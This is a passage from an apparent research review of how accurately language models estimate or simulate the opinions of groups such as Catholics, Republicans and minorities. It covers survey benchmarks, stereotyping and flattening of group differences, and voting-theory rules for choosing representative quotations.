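The same calculation helps with a better model. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how Americans had answered 59 economic questions in a Pew survey, both for the public as a whole and for six groups, including Republicans and Protestants. Its average distance from the survey was 0.267, compared with 0.582 for a flat guess, so it removed 54% of the flat guess's error. The corresponding alignment scores are 0.91 and 0.81. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

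A model can also score well by giving every group roughly the same answer. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) scored models on up to 687 small groups from five countries, such as married, employed women of a certain age and education. It also scored a baseline that gave every group the average across all groups. The baseline was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 runs.

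The comparison somewhat favors the baseline, which used the survey's true average, while a model has to guess it. Most of the runs also used fairly small open models, and only four used a commercial one, GPT-5.6 Terra. Still, the comparison is a useful warning that a model can score well while hiding differences between groups. In the Pew survey of Catholics, 72% of weekly Mass-goers and 92% of those who rarely attend wanted the Church to allow birth control. A model that answered 84% for both would score 0.88 and 0.92 without showing users that the two groups differ.

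Some models barely change their answers when the group changes. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports in its ethics statement that, under natural prompting, replacing a person's entire demographic description changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

### Asking about the group or simulating its members

Researchers can also have a model answer as one member of a group, repeat this many times and count the answers. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared this with asking for the whole distribution of answers at once. They used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and sex.

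For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as an individual member of the group, giving a reason each time. Asking it for the group's percentages instead came closer to the survey in 77.3% of cases. The simulated individuals were too alike, and often all 20 gave the same answer, which helped only when the real group was close to unanimous.

The model's percentages were less accurate for conservatives than for moderates. Their measured accuracy may also be too high, because the survey came out in March 2023 and the model's training text ran to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training text included results broken down by group, but they can't rule out that it contained some summary of the survey.

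Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the better method depends on whether a model has been trained as an assistant. They tested three open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model answered in its own words as a member of a group, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. The models' average distances from the survey results were between 0.415 and 0.457 before assistant training and between 0.573 and 0.703 afterwards, which is about the same as or worse than a guess that splits answers evenly across the categories. Direct estimates, however, were more accurate after assistant training for two of the three models.

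*BehaviorBench* (2026) also reports that most general-purpose models were more accurate at describing a population than at simulating its members. The chatbots people use have had assistant training, so someone who wants to know what Catholics think would probably get a more accurate answer by asking for an estimate than by telling the chatbot to pretend to be a Catholic.

Giving the model more detail about each person doesn't solve the problem. In 2026 Pew built "digital twins" of its survey participants from their demographic profiles and earlier answers. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested a similar design on two American surveys and found that adding demographic profiles to the earlier answers did little to improve predictions about individuals.

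They also gave models one person's earlier answers with a randomly chosen person's profile. The differences between groups then followed the profile more than the person who had given the answers. A simulated panel could therefore reproduce a known gap between Catholics and Protestants mainly by reacting to the word "Catholic". The common test of checking whether a panel shows the expected gap would not catch this.

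### Religion in the Asian surveys

The March 2026 audit by Shankar and colleagues is the most direct attempt to find out whether models do worse on religion. It compared models' log-probabilities with people's answers to Pew surveys in 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-Mini's alignment score fell from 95.2% on non-religious questions to 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 94.6% to 89.9%.

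The finding is less solid than these figures suggest. Shankar and colleagues also sorted the questions by topic.

| Topic | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Demographics | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| Everything else | 92.8% | 89.5% |

The paper describes religion as the lowest-scoring category, but each model did slightly worse on another one. Two other measures, which ignore the order of the answers, hardly changed between religious and non-religious questions. The sorting was also crude. A question counted as religious only if it contained "religion" or "religious", so questions about prayer or God might have been missed.

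These scores also come from prompts that didn't tell the model whose views to give. When the researchers added a line such as "You are a citizen of [country]", the answers to religious questions moved closer to the survey responses. The audit is therefore better evidence about the opinions models express than about their ability to report what Indians or Thais believe.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that models misrepresent religious minorities in particular. Part of the evidence comes from a separate bias test, in which GPT-4o-Mini chose the more plausible of two scenarios about an Indian religious group, one favourable and one unfavourable. It tended to choose the unfavourable scenario for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, and the favourable one for Hindus. But it also leaned towards the favourable one for Sikhs and Christians, who are minorities in India too. The pattern for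 Muslims is worrying, but the test only measures which scenarios about them the model rates as plausible, not whether it reports their opinions accurately.

### What a survey can't settle

A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the answer options. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that a prompt can make a model better at predicting individuals' answers but worse at matching the group's overall distribution. A developer who tuned a chatbot on one measure could lower its score on the other.

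Models also tend to make people sound more decided than they are. The same paper cites a comparison in which human respondents chose "not sure" 16% of the time and simulated respondents chose it 4% of the time. OpinionQA's score leaves out refusals to answer and compares them separately, so a model could score well while attributing opinions to people who declined to state one.

The surveys are often old. Grief-Albert and colleagues used answers from 2019 to test models whose training text ran to 2024 or 2025. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) used surveys from 2017 to 2021 and acknowledges that its prompts didn't specify which period the model should describe. Some apparent errors may reflect real changes in opinion, like the recent five-point fall in Republican support for legal abortion.

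Stating the year in the prompt would help, but it wouldn't show whether the model had worked out the answer or remembered a published result. Testing that requires a survey that hasn't been released yet.

Surveys, like models, can be inaccurate for small groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* includes groups with as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. If such a group were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a model that reported the split exactly would still score only about 0.91 on average because of sampling error in the survey.

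Even large surveys can include too few members of a small group to measure its opinions precisely. Pew interviewed 29,999 people in India, but only 109 of them were Jains, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Its samples in the other Asian countries and territories ranged from about 1,500 to 2,600 people, according to figures in *Sometimes the Model doth preach* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2025). A minority of 2% would have about 30 to 50 respondents in samples of that size.

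A survey can't check whether a model has stated a group's doctrine correctly. Suppose a model is asked whether the Church should allow birth control, and it answers from *Humanae Vitae*, putting all its probability on "no". It scores about 0.16 against American Catholics' answers, although it has the Church's teaching right. Test designers have to specify whether they want doctrine or members' opinions before they can count the answer as a mistake.

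A model can also get a good average score while answering with the leaders' position. If it used the Southern Baptist Convention's position on abortion to describe white evangelicals, it would score about 0.75 on that question. Enough questions like that one would keep the average high despite the score of 0.16 for Catholics on birth control.

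## How models exaggerate and flatten the groups they describe

An alignment score shows how far a model's account of a group is from survey results, but not what kind of mistake the model made. Two models could miss Republicans' average opinion by the same amount, one by making them sound too conservative and the other too moderate. In most tests, models tend to make the first mistake, placing groups further apart than surveys do. They also make the members of each group sound too much alike.

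### Taking the distinctive trait for the typical one

Many people associate the Irish with red hair. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, point out that only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it. Fewer than 2% of people worldwide do, so red hair distinguishes the Irish well without being typical of them. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this mental shortcut as the representativeness heuristic, in which people mistake a group's most distinctive trait for its typical one.

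A likelihood ratio measures how distinctive a trait is:

likelihood ratio = share of the group with the trait / share of the comparison group with the trait

For red hair, the ratio is more than 5. In an invented example, 15% of Catholics and 3% of other Americans think contraception is wrong. The ratio is 5, so someone who relied on it would call opposition to contraception the typical Catholic view, although 85% of these Catholics don't hold it.

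### How far apart models place the parties

Jeoung and colleagues tested whether models exaggerate the positions of American political parties. They took ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Most use a seven-point scale, such as one from 1 for government health insurance to 7 for private insurance. The survey asked Democrats and Republicans to place themselves on the scale, and asked people to place each party. The researchers had six models place the parties and compared their placements with both sets of human answers.

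They measured exaggeration with a number called γ (gamma):

predicted mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × other group's mean

A prediction matches the group's real average when γ is 0 and overshoots it by the full gap between the two groups' averages when γ is 1. The average γ was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for people. If Republicans actually average 5 and Democrats 3, the predicted Republican average would be 1.89 × 5 − 0.89 × 3 = 6.78 with GPT-4's γ and 5.88 with people's.

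GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro both averaged 1.66, which would put the same Republicans at 8.3 on a seven-point scale. An average γ is therefore only a rough guide, and γ varies widely from question to question.

| Question | GPT-4's γ | People's γ |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 2.36 | 1.40 |
| Urban unrest | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| Defence spending | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| Health insurance | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Women's role | 0.05 | 3.26 |
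| Government aid to Black Americans | 0.00 | −0.45 |

A negative γ means the guess was too moderate. People's high figure for women's role is misleading, because Republicans and Democrats differed by only about a quarter of a point on that question, and a guess less than one point too high pushed γ above 3. Without that question, people's average falls to 0.13 and GPT-4's rises to about 1, so GPT-4 usually exaggerated much more than people did.

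These figures also describe only the placements of Republicans. On aid to Black Americans, GPT-4 put the Republican Party at 5.1, which is almost exactly Republicans' own average, so its γ is zero. But it put the Democratic Party at 2.0, while Democrats averaged 3.8. Across the ten questions, GPT-4 put Republicans about half a point too far to the right and Democrats nearly one and a half points too far to the left. People's guesses were off in the same directions, by about 0.2 points for Republicans and 0.3 for Democrats.

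The results for two of the questions suggest that the heuristic is part of the cause. On defence spending, the answer that best distinguished Republicans from Democrats was 6, but Republicans' most common answer was 4. GPT-4 put the party 1.4 points above its members' average. On the scale from liberal to conservative, 6 was both the most distinctive answer and the most common one, and GPT-4's estimate was only 0.9 points too high.

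Some of the apparent exaggeration may also come from the wording. The models placed "the Republican Party", while Republicans placed themselves, and a party's leaders can hold different views from its members. Gemini Pro put the party at the strictest point of the abortion scale, where the law never permits abortion, in every run, while Republicans' own average was 2.36 out of 4. Republican platforms from 1980 to 2016 supported a constitutional amendment to protect the unborn, so Gemini's answer was much closer to the party's official position than to its members' opinions.

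The wording can't easily explain why GPT-4 exaggerated more than people did, since both were placing the party, though it might if GPT-4 knew the platforms better than most voters do. The age of the data could also matter, because the survey answers span decades in which the parties moved apart, while a model asked about a party presumably describes a recent version of it.

### Describing a group as outsiders see it

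Misportrayal means describing a group as outsiders see it instead of as its members see themselves. To detect it, researchers need descriptions of the group from both outsiders and members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, collected both from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined someone with another identity would.

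The researchers then told four models from 2023 to speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 answers per question. They used six similarity measures to see whether these answers were closer to members' own answers or to outsiders' imitations.

One question asked what it is like to have the identity in American society. With six measures and four models, each identity had 24 comparisons. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models were closer to the outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women. For White people the figure was only 15, so the same group can fare badly on one kind of question and reasonably well on another. (The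 six measures score the same answers, so these counts contain less independent evidence than they seem to.)

The researchers found no misportrayal on a third kind of task, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Changing the identity hardly changed people's answers or the models'.

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person has little reason to start there when giving their views on immigration, though a sighted person imagining blindness might well do so.

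Wang and colleagues think misportrayal arises because text rarely carries its author's identity. A blind woman who writes about taxes probably won't mention that she is blind, so a model can't connect her opinions with blindness. The word "blind" appears mostly in discussions of blindness, often by sighted people. Similarly, White Americans seldom mention being White, while other people have more reason to bring it up. This explanation fits the groups with the clearest results, but the researchers didn't examine the training text to confirm it.

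The study didn't include religions. If the explanation is right, Catholics may be at less risk than most groups, because many of them write about Catholicism and make it clear that they are Catholic. A small religion that appears online mainly in news stories and the accounts of former members would be at greater risk.

### Too little variety inside a group

Flattening means showing less variety within a group than the group really has. Wang and colleagues found it far more consistently than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three in 100 attempts.

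When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is when other people ignore one's pronouns. One participant said they used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. The models' description is true of many non-binary people, but a reader who saw nothing else would miss the disagreements and differences among them.

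Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely answer. This explanation is doubtful for the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If 84% of passages continue with "yes" and 16% with "no", the usual training rule penalises a model least when it gives "yes" a probability of 84%, and more when it gives "yes" 100%. Training on human preferences is a more likely cause, because raters choose the answer they prefer and the model learns to produce similar ones.

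One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, flattened groups even though its makers had removed moralising answers from its training data. But it was still trained on chatbot conversations, so its results can't show how a model without any such training would behave.

Flattening may also be worse for some groups than for others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 very short stories, biographies and similar texts about Americans of different races and sexes. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, but only 0.04 between women and men. The study didn't compare the texts with real people's lives, so it measures how unequally the model treated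 the groups, not how much variety it left out.

Flattening can also make two groups look further apart than they are. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would answer yes to a question. Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in answers, because both groups are divided. If a model gives every member their group's most common answer, the whole first group says yes and the whole second group says no. The gap grows from 20 points to 100, and group membership now explains all the variation, even though the model was right about which answer was more common in each group.

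### Tests on newer models

The models in those studies are now obsolete, but later ones have similar faults. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on surveys of Americans and of people in 63 countries. For both real and simulated respondents, they measured how much of the variation in answers a group label explained. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

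Those are the most extreme cases. When the models gave single answers, the median excess was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and the survey. The more capable models were no better than the smallest one, and often worse. As before, asking for percentages gave better overall results, but the models still treated group labels as more informative than they are. A chatbot could therefore describe Americans as a whole accurately and still exaggerate how far liberals and conservatives differ.

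Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions before a survey of the Baltimore area, so the model couldn't have remembered the results. They built a simulated resident for each of 1,271 people who had answered the previous year's survey, and asked these simulated residents 22 new questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for simulated answers and 0.10 for real ones. The model again flattened the differences between people, even though each simulated resident came with a detailed profile and answers to 258 earlier questions.

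GPT-4.1 did better on differences between groups. It ranked the questions well by how much they would divide city residents from county residents (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect) and Black residents from White residents (0.68), but failed to do so for conservatives and liberals (0.08). But the questions were mostly about everyday local matters on which conservatives and liberals barely differed, and even the rankings from two random halves of the real respondents agreed only weakly (0.35).

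*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people's answers varied less than real people's on 154 of 164 measures.

Exaggeration can appear even where no real difference exists. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what they saw, or what members of various groups would see. GPT-4o mini also predicted what group members would see. A model then classified each answer as a Republican's or a Democrat's from the words alone, a task with 50% accuracy by chance. It was right for 49% of people's own answers, 65% of people's predictions about the two parties, and 90% of GPT-4o mini's predictions. The classifier was also GPT-4o mini, but Llama 3.2 gave a similar pattern.

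When told to answer *as* a Republican or a Democrat, GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference between them (51%). The stereotypes appeared when it was asked what the groups would see, which is closer to what a user asks of a chatbot. Asking a model to report a group's views usually gives more accurate survey percentages than role-play, but this result suggests that it may also invite stereotypes when the model has no facts about the group.

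Models sometimes make groups too similar instead. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge 131 moral scenarios in the roles of 1,144 detailed characters. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same answer for every character in 17 of the scenarios. Evidently, a character's politics can nearly determine a model's answer to a familiar survey question but barely affect its answer to an unfamiliar dilemma.

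Models can also make larger errors for one party than for the other. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* reports that on a question about vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error was 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats, and GPT-5.4-mini's was 1.4 times as large. Stereotyping could produce this pattern, but so could real disagreement among Republicans about vaccines, which would make any one Republican's answer harder to predict.

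One possible reason models exaggerate is that people write about groups mainly by comparing them. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about the election manifestos of eight Japanese and South Korean parties. When asked which party in a country emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. But when asked how much one party emphasized an issue, on a four-level scale, they were right only 22% of the time. Answering "not a stated priority" every time would have scored 38%.

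This test used official positions as its standard, so differences between a party's leaders and its members can't explain the errors. It measured how much space a party gave an issue, not which side the party took. If models make the same kind of error about opinions, a model may have learned that Republicans are to the right of Democrats on health insurance without learning by how much.

It is less clear whether current models still misportray groups, because newer tests mostly measure other things. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, found that five open models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than 193 human raters did. But the study compared the models with the raters' views of 50 groups, not with each group's view of itself.

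Even a model that exaggerates a group's views can describe them more accurately than its user would. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, but Republicans were moderately supportive. A chatbot playing a Republican was far more accurate than the Democrats' own beliefs. Republicans had a more accurate view of Democrats to begin with, so they had less to learn from a chatbot.

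### What the remedies achieved

People can sometimes correct a bias once they know about it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried telling the models about theirs. In one prompt, they explained the representativeness heuristic before asking the question. In another, they asked the model to give reasons for its answer. In a third, they showed the model its first answer along with the explanation and asked for a revision.

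To score the results, the researchers took the answer that most sharply separated the two parties in the model's responses and divided its likelihood ratio by the share of real Republicans who gave that answer. GPT-4's average score fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 with revision, but Llama 3 8B's rose from 11 to 17 with the warning. Jeoung and colleagues conclude that such prompts can reduce stereotyping but not eliminate it.

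Even that is uncertain from the published figures. The researchers added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so the highest possible ratio depends on how often they ran the model. If GPT-4 gave an answer for Republicans in all 20 runs and never for Democrats, the ratio would be 21. With five runs it would be 6. On four of the ten questions, GPT-4's score fell in exactly the proportion of 21 to 6, both with the warning and with the request for reasons. This would happen if the researchers had run the new prompts only five times and GPT-4 had separated the parties as completely as before. The paper mentions no number of runs other than 20, so this explanation is an inference, but the possibility makes the drop weak evidence that either prompt worked.

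Wang and colleagues tried to get more varied answers from GPT-4 by raising its temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. At 1.4, its text became incoherent, and its answers were still less varied than people's on every measure except one that counted unusual words and phrases. Jeoung and colleagues found that a higher temperature made GPT-4's placements of the parties vary more from run to run, but the average placements stayed about as far from the members' answers as before.

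Wang and colleagues somewhat reduced misportrayal by replacing labels such as "Black man" with names common in the group, such as Darnell Pierre. The names often moved the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real group members, though not for Black men on Llama 2. They made less difference for White men and women. The results modestly support the idea that models lack information about who wrote what, since authors' names often appear beside their text. But many groups have no distinctive names, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, who were among the most misportrayed.

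A much longer description can help more. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had open models without assistant training write fictional life-story interviews averaging about 2,500 tokens. The models then answered questions as each character about the character's own party and the other one. In the best case, the answers were 87% closer to real people's than those from earlier methods. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a chatbot would have to generate hundreds of such characters to answer one question about Republicans.

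Further training on real answers has had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that their models still invented stereotypes after training on participants' responses. In the Baltimore study, training GPT-4.1 on an earlier survey helped it predict which questions would divide opinion most, but its simulated residents still agreed with one another too much.

The largest improvement came when Attia and Chudziak put the correct level of emphasis for all four parties in the prompt, which raised accuracy from 22% to 96%. The models could clearly use the scale but had lacked the information. In this test the prompt contained the answer, but a chatbot asked about Republicans or Catholics would first have to find a good survey.

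## Choosing quotations so that minorities inside a group are heard

Even a good survey leaves out most of what members would say in their own words. A model sometimes has those words, from consultation replies, forum posts or interviews. Suppose a diocese invites Catholics to write in about contraception, and someone asks a model to summarize the replies or pick five quotations from them. The model could describe the most common view accurately and still leave out one that a quarter of the writers share.

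### How well summaries cover minority opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this with ten questions on subjects such as tariffs and tipping. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from Americans on each question, and five models summarised batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including representativeness (how far the summary reflected their own view).

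To score more summaries than people could read, the researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, but for the best general-purpose model they tried, the correlation was about 0.20. By this measure, the 18 models they compared differed little in overall quality, and summaries stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to summarize.

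The researchers then collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways:

- Self-reported: the writer answered yes when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States.
- Detected by content: software compared the meaning of each reply with others on the same side or topic, and picked out the most unusual ones.

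Every model's summaries represented self-reported minorities less well than they represented other people. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was about 0.02 on AI. For minorities detected by content, the gap averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, and about 0.036 when the researchers extended the test to all ten questions. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of about 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain the effect. The effect is modest, since one point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 here and 0.036 is less than a third of that.

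The two definitions picked out mostly different people. Fewer than 10% of those in at least one of the minorities were in both. On tariffs, the published figures imply that each minority had about 110 members out of 1,000 and that about 18 people belonged to both, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Some people who said their opinion was a minority one held a common view, such as being unsure what tariffs would do. The software, in contrast, picked out someone who used AI for help with brewing kombucha but hadn't called their own opinion unusual.

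Neither definition quite captures a bloc of members who share a dissenting view. The software looked for odd replies within each side of the tariff debate, so it wouldn't count someone on the less popular side who gave that side's usual reasons. Leaving out a quarter of the writers would be much worse than leaving out a detail like the kombucha, which a summary can reasonably do. These results are only indirect evidence that summaries leave out such blocs.

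Wording prompts in terms of how often opinions occur may help. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that this made summaries fairer, especially with larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that such prompting is less reliable in smaller models, which may struggle to work out the frequencies. It also cites research in which summaries with similar meanings differed in whether they left out minority views, so a general quality check can miss the problem. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, raises the same problem with existing checks and proposes auditing how well a summary represents the people who replied.

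### A rule from voting theory

Choosing five statements from hundreds is like electing a committee of five, with the statements as candidates and each community member approving as many as they like. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed a minimum standard for such elections. With n community members and k places, if any n/k members all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve a statement that is chosen. The standard uses n/k because k places shared among n members make one place for every n/k of them.

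Suppose 100 Catholics reply to the diocese and there are five places, so the threshold is 20. Sixty accept contraception, 25 reject it, and 15 accept it only for medical reasons. Each bloc approves at least five statements of its own and none of anyone else's. The five most approved statements then all come from the 60, and none come from the other 40 people. This breaks the rule, because the 25 are numerous enough to deserve a place. Four statements from the 60 and one from the 25 would be acceptable, since the 15 fall short of the threshold.

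In real groups, members of a bloc don't all approve the same things, and the rule doesn't guarantee each of them a statement. Up to 19 of the 25 can be left without one, since any 20 would be enough to object.

A simple procedure always meets the standard. It picks the statement with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the people who remain. Suppose that after five picks, 20 members who all approve the same statement approve none of the ones picked. At least 20 of the remaining people must have approved each pick, or the procedure would have picked the 20 members' statement instead. But five picks with at least 20 new people each would account for all 100 members, so those 20 could not have been left out.

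In the diocese, this procedure picks one statement from each bloc, including the 15, and leaves two places to fill in any way. But it can give too much weight to lone voices. Aziz and colleagues give an example with three places and 100 voters. Of these, 98 approve the same two candidates, and the other two voters each approve a different candidate whom nobody else approves. The procedure elects both of the lone voters' candidates and only one of the two that the 98 voters approve.

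They therefore also define a stricter standard, extended justified representation. If a bloc is twice the threshold and agrees on two statements, at least one of its members must approve two of the chosen statements. If it is three times the threshold and agrees on three, at least one member must approve three. The 60 are three times the threshold, so they are entitled to three places. A variant of the simple procedure sets aside only 20 approvers after each pick, which lets a large bloc win again.

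| Rule | Bloc of 60 | Bloc of 25 | Bloc of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most approved | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Justified representation | At least 1 | At least 1 | No guarantee |
| Extended justified representation | At least 3 | At least 1 | No guarantee |
| Procedure that sets aside 20 people per pick | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is also the best for readers who judge how common a view is from the people quoted. But neither standard requires a place for the 15, who get one only because of the procedure used. That procedure meets the stricter standard in this example but doesn't always do so. Of the rules Aziz and colleagues consider, only proportional approval voting always meets it. This method counts a member's first approved statement as one point, the second as half a point, the third as a third, and so on. Here it gives three places to the 60 and one to the 25. The last place is a tie between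 the 60 and the 15, because a fourth statement for the 60 and a first for the 15 would each add 15 points. The surest way to include the 15 is to quote more people. With seven places, the threshold falls to just over 14, and they qualify.

### What the rule changes in practice

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tests justified representation on comments about American campus protests. The comments came from two sessions, with about 300 participants each, on Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on other people's. The researchers chose eight comments for each of ten questions. When they chose the eight with the most approvals, 18% of participants approved none of them, and the selection satisfied justified representation on only three questions. Requiring justified representation cut the share of participants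 who approved none to 5%, while total approvals fell by only about 5%. On every question, one or two comments were enough to meet the requirement, which left at least six places for popular ones.

That last result also shows how little the rule requires when opinions fall into a few large blocs. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared the rule with several alternatives on Remesh questions about protest. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most approved statements left at least as many people unrepresented as choosing at random. Methods based on justified representation did best when only two or three statements could be chosen. When more could be chosen, a method that just spread its choices across the range of opinions sometimes did better. "Bridging", which favours statements that win approval across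 political groups, fell in between and requires knowing everyone's politics.

In both studies, each participant voted on only a few statements, and Remesh used a model to estimate their votes on the rest. A wrong estimate could make someone look represented when they aren't. This is less worrying because Hafid and colleagues got similar results on data from a British citizens' assembly where every vote was real. Forum posts and interviews may come with no votes, so a model would have to infer from each person's words what else they would approve.

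### Writing new statements instead of choosing them

Language models can also write statements that no member wrote but many would accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a stricter rule, balanced justified representation, which matches each statement to an equal share of the members. To choose five statements for 100 people, the process looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, sets those 20 aside, and repeats with the rest. A model writes the candidate statements and predicts each person's ratings.

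Fish and colleagues proved that the process satisfies their rule if the model does both jobs perfectly. GPT-4o didn't do them perfectly, but its predictions were off by less than one point on average on a seven-point scale. In August 2024 they used the process to turn 100 Americans' written views on abortion into five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

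Another 100 Americans rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o all the replies and asked for five statements, the figures were 78 and three. The elaborate process did only slightly better, so the trial is stronger evidence that GPT-4o could summarise abortion opinions than that it needed a voting rule to do so.

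The Habermas Machine looks for a single statement that a whole group can endorse. Google DeepMind researchers presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). One model drafts statements from the participants' written opinions, another predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The participants then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it. The study's 5,734 participants tended to prefer the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%.

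The machine treated minority views differently from the way ordinary summarisers do. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minority views too much weight. One possible reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to criticise.

A statement that everyone can endorse is useful to a group making a decision, but it can describe the group's views poorly. All 100 Catholics in the example might endorse "Married couples should take decisions about children seriously", which hides the disagreement that the user asked about. The user would learn far more from five statements, each with the size of the bloc that endorses it. Systems write these statements rather than quoting them from people, so a chatbot that attributed one to "a Catholic" would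 be inventing a source.

Several newer systems rely on models for more of the process. In *Habermolt* (2026), people delegate the discussion to AI representatives. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) design a way for a chatbot to consult simulated people before it answers. The chatbot might keep simulations of 1,000 individuals and choose ten for each question, using a criterion related to justified representation. They prove that such a small group can approximately represent a whole population if people's preferences have a fairly simple structure and each simulation is faithful to the person it copies.

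In tests on political questions and personal advice, their method met the proportionality standard more often than random selection did. But they checked the ten against the other simulations, not against people. Models tend to make simulated members of a group too alike, and no selection rule can recover a minority view that none of the simulations expresses.

### Who replied and who organised them

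All of these rules work only with the people who took part. If the diocese hears mostly from Catholics who attend Mass every week, the rule will divide the five places fairly among them and leave other Catholics out. Consultation replies often reflect activist opinion, since the people who care most are the most likely to write. Revel and colleagues raise a similar problem for websites, where it isn't clear whether to count every user or only those who saw a post.

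Even a representative sample may not stay representative. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) describes an online discussion in Singapore where this happened, partly because technology is a barrier for some groups, such as the elderly. Using AI to run the discussion may also skew participation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Weighting the replies, as pollsters do, would help the diocese only if enough occasional churchgoers had written in.

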